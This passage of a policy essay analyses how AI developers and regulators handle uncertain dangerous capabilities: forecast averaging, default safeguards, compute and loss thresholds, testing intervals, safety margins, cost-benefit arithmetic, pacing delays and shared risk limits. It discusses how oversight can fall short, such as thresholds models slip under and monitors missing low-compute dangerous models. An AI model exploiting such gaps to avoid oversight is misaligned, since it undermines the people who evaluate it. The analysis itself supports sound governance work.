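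An average may also describe an outcome that neither model predicts. If 100 million people receive the dose in the linear-or-threshold example, an averaged risk of one in a million means 100 expected cases. But there is a 1% chance that the linear model is right and there will be 10,000 cases, and a 99% chance that the threshold model is right and there will be none. For a regulator who wants to minimise the expected number of cases, the average is still the right number. Someone who particularly wants to avoid a disaster, or who could wait for better evidence before deciding, needs to see the two possibilities separately.

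Averaging quantities is riskier than averaging probabilities. If a smooth curve predicts that the next model will succeed in 0.1% of attacks and a jump model predicts 80%, their equal-weight average is about 40%, which is far from both predictions. A curve like Epoch AI's hyperbola can distort the average even more. If it goes to infinity within the forecast period, giving it any weight above zero makes the average grow without limit as that date approaches. Averaging the probabilities of exceeding a stated level avoids this problem because probabilities cannot exceed one.

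Reporting each curve separately addresses several of these objections and takes no extra calculation, since the forecaster needs the separate results anyway. It works best if the evaluator also states how much the weights matter. Suppose a developer would add safeguards if the chance of onset in the next tenfold step were above 10%. In the example, the averaged forecast reaches 10% when the weight on the jump model is about 26%. The evaluator could report a 2% chance of onset if the ability grows smoothly and a 33% chance if it jumps, and add that there is a case for safeguards if the developer thinks the chance of a jump is at least about one in four. People who can't agree on an exact weight may still agree on whether it is above one in four.

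## What should be assumed about a model whose dangerous capabilities are uncertain?

A developer still has to decide how to release a model when one curve gives a 2% chance of a dangerous ability and another gives 33%. Chemical regulators handle this kind of uncertainty with default assumptions. AI companies and lawmakers have also adopted defaults, though they seldom call them that.

### Defaults in use

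EPA's guidelines suggest asking what triggers a default, what evidence justifies dropping it, and who decides. The table gives the answers for five defaults in AI.

| Default | What triggers it | What lifts it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 | The company cannot show that the model is far enough below a capability threshold | A finding that the model has not passed the threshold | Anthropic |
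| OpenAI's "High" rating for GPT-5 | The model might be able to help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon | A finding that it cannot | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind's alerts | A score above a preset level on an early-warning test | A fuller assessment that the model is still below the dangerous level | Google DeepMind |
| The EU's presumption of systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Arguments from the developer that its model is an exception | The European Commission |
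| California's definition of a frontier model | More than 10²⁶ training operations | Nothing, unless the law changes | The state legislature |

Anthropic first used its default in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against misuse for biological and similar weapons, although it had not determined whether the model needed it. Its policy required this protection if a model reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not shown that the model was far enough below the threshold. Anthropic had shown this for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 did clearly better on the key tests, and Anthropic wrote in its full report that it could no longer rule out that the protection was needed.

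Anthropic bears the burden of proof, as a chemical manufacturer does under EPA's linear default. But the manufacturer has to convince EPA, whereas Anthropic built the model, ran the tests and judged the results itself.

Proving that a model lacks an ability is hard. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined part of an argument that a model could not help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. To be 95% confident in that part, a developer would need 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each component, overall confidence would be only about 70%. Barrett and colleagues add that several separate arguments for the same claim could give more confidence than a single line of argument.

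*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, also describes a method that takes less work. If a new model consistently scores lower than one the company has already judged safe, the company can infer that the new model is safe too. This works for smaller models but not for a company's most capable model, as Opus 4 was, because the company has no stronger model to compare it with.

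In August 2025, OpenAI similarly rated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" in biology and chemistry and turned on the matching safeguards. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Using these ratings to date when models gained this ability might therefore place it too early.

Google DeepMind tries to act before the question arises by defining critical capability levels and setting the alert thresholds on its early-warning tests somewhat below them. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The company judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a successor might reach it within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards. Under this approach, the company must prepare once a model passes the alert threshold and apply full protection once it reaches the critical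 level, much as in the graded approach to radiation.

Anthropic's February 2026 policy no longer specifies in advance which test results mark a threshold, so the company has to make an overall argument about risk. Anterola and colleagues note that the new policy also dropped cyberattacks as a category. The previous version had listed them but left the threshold undecided. Two months after the new policy, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which completed the simulated network attack.

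The change makes sense because fixed tests quickly become too easy for new models. But a company that chooses its criteria after seeing the results can more easily reach the conclusion it wants. EPA has the same weakness, but independent panels review its departures from its defaults. Anthropic's closest equivalent is the outside evaluators from METR who work inside the company. METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted parts of its October assessment, but Anthropic decided what to redact.

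### Compute thresholds in law

As Koessler and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, and places stricter requirements on their developers. This classification requires no capability test, but a developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission decides. The rule is a default in EPA's sense because it applies automatically unless evidence justifies an exception.

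California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and has no such procedure for exceptions. Developers of models above the threshold must publish safety information with each release and report serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

A compute threshold is easy to check, even before training. Its weakness became clearer in December 2026, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) adds that many of the models used considerably less and that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as the first stage of training.

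Some of these models were among the most capable in the world when they came out. "Most" allows for exceptions, and a reply to backslashN's post suggests that the largest Claude models probably did use more. California's law would then cover Anthropic as a company but exclude many of the models it releases.

The models that fall below a fixed compute line also become more capable every year. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that once needed 10²⁶ operations to reach a given ability would need only 10²⁵ about two years and one month later. Lowering the line tenfold would offset those two years of gains, after which lawmakers would have to lower it again. The lower line would also cover more models that are no longer near the frontier.

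Anthropic favours lowering the training-compute threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, company co-founder Sam McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had recommended 10²⁵ since June. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also wants rules to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

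The disclosure also matters for international agreements. backslashN considers it very bad news for proposals to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters, because a dangerous model might need less compute than the monitors are looking for. According to the reply, this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. If better methods cut the requirement from 3 × 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁶, a monitor looking for runs of 10²⁶ would still catch the model, but only just.

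Another option is to set limits on loss, which reflects better methods as well as more compute. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a set milestone. Better oversight would therefore allow a company to pass the limit, even if its next model were more dangerous.

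Kaplan's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), agrees that loss is a good predictor of how strong a model will be after the first stage of training. But developers measure it before reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore have very different capabilities at release, and a company could stay under the limit while its models became more dangerous.

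### How large should the margin be?

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, advise companies to leave an adequate margin of safety below any threshold, to allow for errors in estimating risk. The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires a similar margin to allow for weak elicitation and for safeguards that might fail. The code gives no number for the margin, so each company proposes its own and the Commission's AI Office can question it. Signatories must also describe tiers of risk and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions.

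An AI company could build its margin from uncertainty factors, as toxicologists do, using one factor for each thing it doesn't know. It could apply these factors to effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. A model trained with twice the compute, using methods twice as efficient, has four times the effective compute.

The first thing a company doesn't know is what happens between tests. Suppose that a dangerous ability will begin somewhere in the next thousandfold of effective compute, and that every point on a logarithmic scale is equally likely. If the company tests a model at every fourfold increase, the chance that the ability begins in any given step is

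log 4 / log 1,000 = 20%.

The table compares other intervals. The last two columns show how far the effective compute of the first model to reveal the ability exceeds the amount needed to acquire it.

| Increase between tests | Tests needed to cover the range | Chance of onset in a given step | Typical (median) overshoot | Largest overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10 | 10% | 1.4-fold | 2-fold |
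| 4-fold | 5 | 20% | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 6-fold | 4 | 26% | 2.4-fold | 6-fold |
| 10-fold | 3 | 33% | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |

Anthropic's 2024 policy used a fourfold increase as one trigger for a full assessment, and Google DeepMind aimed that year to test at every sixfold increase. Testing at smaller increases reduces the overshoot, but the company still passes the point of onset because it discovers the ability only in a model that already has it. After a twofold overshoot, the ability would still be weak if the curve is gradual, but it could already be close to full strength if the curve is steep.

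To stop before a dangerous ability appears, a company needs an earlier warning sign. Suppose the sign is success at an easier task, which models can do with 1/M of the effective compute needed for the dangerous one, and the company tests at every s-fold increase in effective compute. If M is at least s, at least one tested model will show the sign before any model has the dangerous ability. If M is smaller, the chance of a warning is log M / log s. For example, if the company tests at every fourfold increase and the sign appears at half the necessary compute, the chance is 50%.

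These numbers are realistic for the fine-tuning experiments of Snell and colleagues. They could forecast two tests from a quarter of the necessary compute, so fourfold spacing would have given a warning every time on those. Two other tests required about half the necessary compute, so the same spacing would have given a warning half the time.

Weak elicitation requires a second factor. If an attacker with better tools can get as much out of a model as the company would from one with three times the effective compute, the attacker will have the ability at a third of the compute at which the company's own tests would find it. Combined with the first factor of 4, this means the warning sign must appear at 1/12 of that compute. Toxicologists multiply their factors in the same way. In both cases, the combined margin is usually larger than necessary because it assumes that everything goes wrong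 at once.

Large margins are also a greater burden in AI than the arithmetic suggests. A margin of 12 covers 36% of the thousandfold range on a logarithmic scale, so the company might have to protect two fourfold generations of models that turn out to be harmless. A toxicologist applies the factor to a dose that has already been tested, but nobody can measure M for an ability that no model has, so companies have to guess it from other abilities. If the ability appears without an earlier sign, M is 1 and no alert level will give a warning.

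### Weighing the two errors

A company can protect a model that doesn't need it or leave a dangerous one unprotected. Let p be the probability that the model has the ability, H the expected harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and c the cost of the safeguards. Protecting the model is the better choice when

pH > c, or p > c/H.

Both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define catastrophic risks partly by damage of more than $1 billion. Suppose an unprotected model with the ability has a 10% chance of causing $1 billion in damage, so the expected harm, H, is $100 million. Safeguards cost $10 million and are assumed to work perfectly. In the table, p is 20%, the chance of onset in one fourfold step.

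| | Model lacks the ability | Model has it | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | $100 million | $20 million |
| Safeguards | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |

The company should protect the model even though it is 80% likely to be harmless. The two options cost the same when the chance that the model is dangerous is 10%, and here that chance is 20%.

The company can use the same figures to decide what evidence is enough to drop the default assumption. Suppose it runs a test that never gives a false alarm but misses the ability in half of the models that have it, and the test does not detect the ability. The probability that the model has it falls from 20% to 11%, which is still too high to remove the safeguards. If the test misses only 30% of capable models, the probability falls to 7% and the company can remove them. A test that was always right would be worth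 up to $8 million, because the company could then pay for safeguards only when the model needed them.

The evidence has to be much stronger for worse harms. If the possible damage is $10 billion, the break-even probability falls to 1%, and a model's failure on a test can lift the default only if the test misses no more than about 4% of capable models. Even the 95% confidence targeted in Barrett and colleagues' example would not be enough, because it leaves a 5% chance that the model has the ability.

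These calculations favour precaution when the safeguards impose little burden, as they did for Opus 4. Anthropic used classifiers, smaller AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers, to block extended help with weapons without restricting most other uses. The company reported a moderate increase in computing costs and acknowledged that the classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions. It also introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that store the model, which would slow a thief trying to copy it. Withholding a model or delaying the next one is a much greater burden, so the probability of danger has to be higher to justify it.

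The calculation also depends on how a company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through the company's servers. The factor is lower for a service restricted to trusted customers, and it can be higher for open weights, which anyone can copy and strip of safeguards. In the example, a factor of 0.2 for trusted customers would give a break-even probability of 50%, and a factor of 3 for open weights would give about 3%. A company can also withdraw a service that turns out to be dangerous, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

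In this example, the decision also depends on who makes it. If the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, H is $10 million for the company, and protecting the model would break even only if the company were certain that the model had the ability. A company that considered only its own costs would therefore leave almost any model unprotected. Reputation, liability and conscience all give companies reasons to protect their models, but a regulator would not need to rely on them.

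All the inputs are guesses, and H is probably the least reliable. The calculation is more useful for finding what a decision depends on than for making it automatically. People who disagree about safeguards can use it to find out whether they disagree about the model, the damage or the cost.

### Waiting, and preparing for the worst

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that he had become convinced of this over the preceding months, partly because AI had been advancing drastically fast since about the summer. The case rests on the problems described so far. If developers discover abilities only after onset, and each model helps build the next one faster, the time between the first warning and the full danger may become too short for them to respond.

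*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports the training delay.

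Unlike the other defaults, the waiting period ends on a fixed date regardless of the evidence. That makes it simple to enforce and hard to argue away, but its value depends on how people use the time. Sixty to 90 days is enough to run automated tests and look for ways around the safeguards, but much too short for a laboratory trial with novices if that takes eight months. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, 60 to 90 days is half to three-quarters of the doubling time, and Anthropic's 14 days is about a ninth.

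Delay also harms people. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He rejects a general pause, partly because of these benefits and partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The benefits also count against a shorter delay, though less strongly. A precautionary rule with no stopping point could also become very expensive, as critics of "as low as reasonably achievable" say happened with radiation.

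Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei's role. He agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but sees Anthropic's lead in the race and its preparations to sell shares to the public as reasons not to trust the industry to police itself. His objection is more to voluntary defaults than to precaution, and Amodei's call for legislation partly answers it. The objection would still apply if lawmakers let companies judge their own evidence.

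Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question the emphasis on capabilities. They accept that slowing down can provide valuable time, and they expect AI to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than capability will, and that highly capable models will remain widely available. They therefore want a range of defences, and they call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected one. They also report that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by frontier AI agents, which they take as a sign that AI cannot yet do open-ended research.

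Resilience lowers H. If better backups and faster repair of software flaws halve the damage from an attack, the expected loss without safeguards in the example falls from $20 million to $10 million, and the break-even probability doubles to 20%. Resilience also reduces the damage from attacks that use another company's model or no model at all. Its benefit doesn't depend on forecasting when an ability will appear, which is a considerable advantage for an evaluator who cannot choose between a gradual curve and a jump.

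But resilience has to be in place before the attack. Deaths from an engineered virus can't be undone the way a hospital can restore its computers from a backup. If society needs five years to prepare and the dangerous capability may appear in one, resilience can't replace a delay, though it could reduce the number of delays needed later. Kapoor and colleagues' evidence is also stronger against a forecast of runaway AI research than against precaution over cyberattacks, where models have already succeeded.

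Both sides have to account for what other developers do. Suppose that three-quarters of would-be attackers can switch to an equally capable model without safeguards. The first company's safeguards then prevent only $25 million of the expected harm instead of $100 million, and the probability at which they are worth their cost rises from 10% to 40%. Each company therefore has less reason to use safeguards if it expects the others not to.

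### Common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum to deal with this problem. They cite METR's review of 12 company policies, which found capability thresholds in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Companies' thresholds often measure different things. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks depends on how much additional harm a model would cause, while OpenAI's "High" threshold depends on what the model can do, such as carrying out a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

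Their solution is to translate both into expected harm per year. The harm that AI adds through each type of attack is

N₁P₁h₁ − N₀P₀h₀,

where N is the number of attempts, P the probability of success and h the damage from each success, with 1 for attacks with AI and 0 for attacks without it.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million, for a total of $100 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $180 million, so AI adds $80 million. With the exposure factors used above, the same model would add $16 million if only trusted customers could use it and $240 million if it were released with open weights. If the threshold were $100 million for all three kinds of release, only open weights would require further safeguards.

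An auditor could check each number in such a calculation more easily than a phrase such as "severe scale". But the numbers are not yet good enough to enforce. Anterola and colleagues describe their own values as illustrative and want better ones from expert elicitation, incident records and more realistic tests. The formula also treats one billion-dollar disaster and a thousand million-dollar thefts as equal, though most people would probably pay more to prevent the disaster.

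Other industries set limits of this kind. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. These regulators can draw on long records of equipment failures and accidents, whereas AI forecasters have few records to draw on, and new products come out every few months.

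For now, Koessler and colleagues would use risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. They expect explicit limits to make it harder for companies to change what counts as acceptable after seeing the results. But a company that must stay under a risk limit has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set the limits, since doing so involves weighing benefits to some people against risks to others.

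For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues would measure the past rate of progress and set the threshold at a substantial break from it, instead of estimating harm. They think this could cover the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Someone would still have to determine how fast progress is. If the threshold were twice the old pace, METR's autumn estimate for Anthropic could not show whether the company had crossed it, because the estimate's interval includes values above and below two. Regulators would have to say in advance whether such a result counts as a crossing, which means choosing another default.
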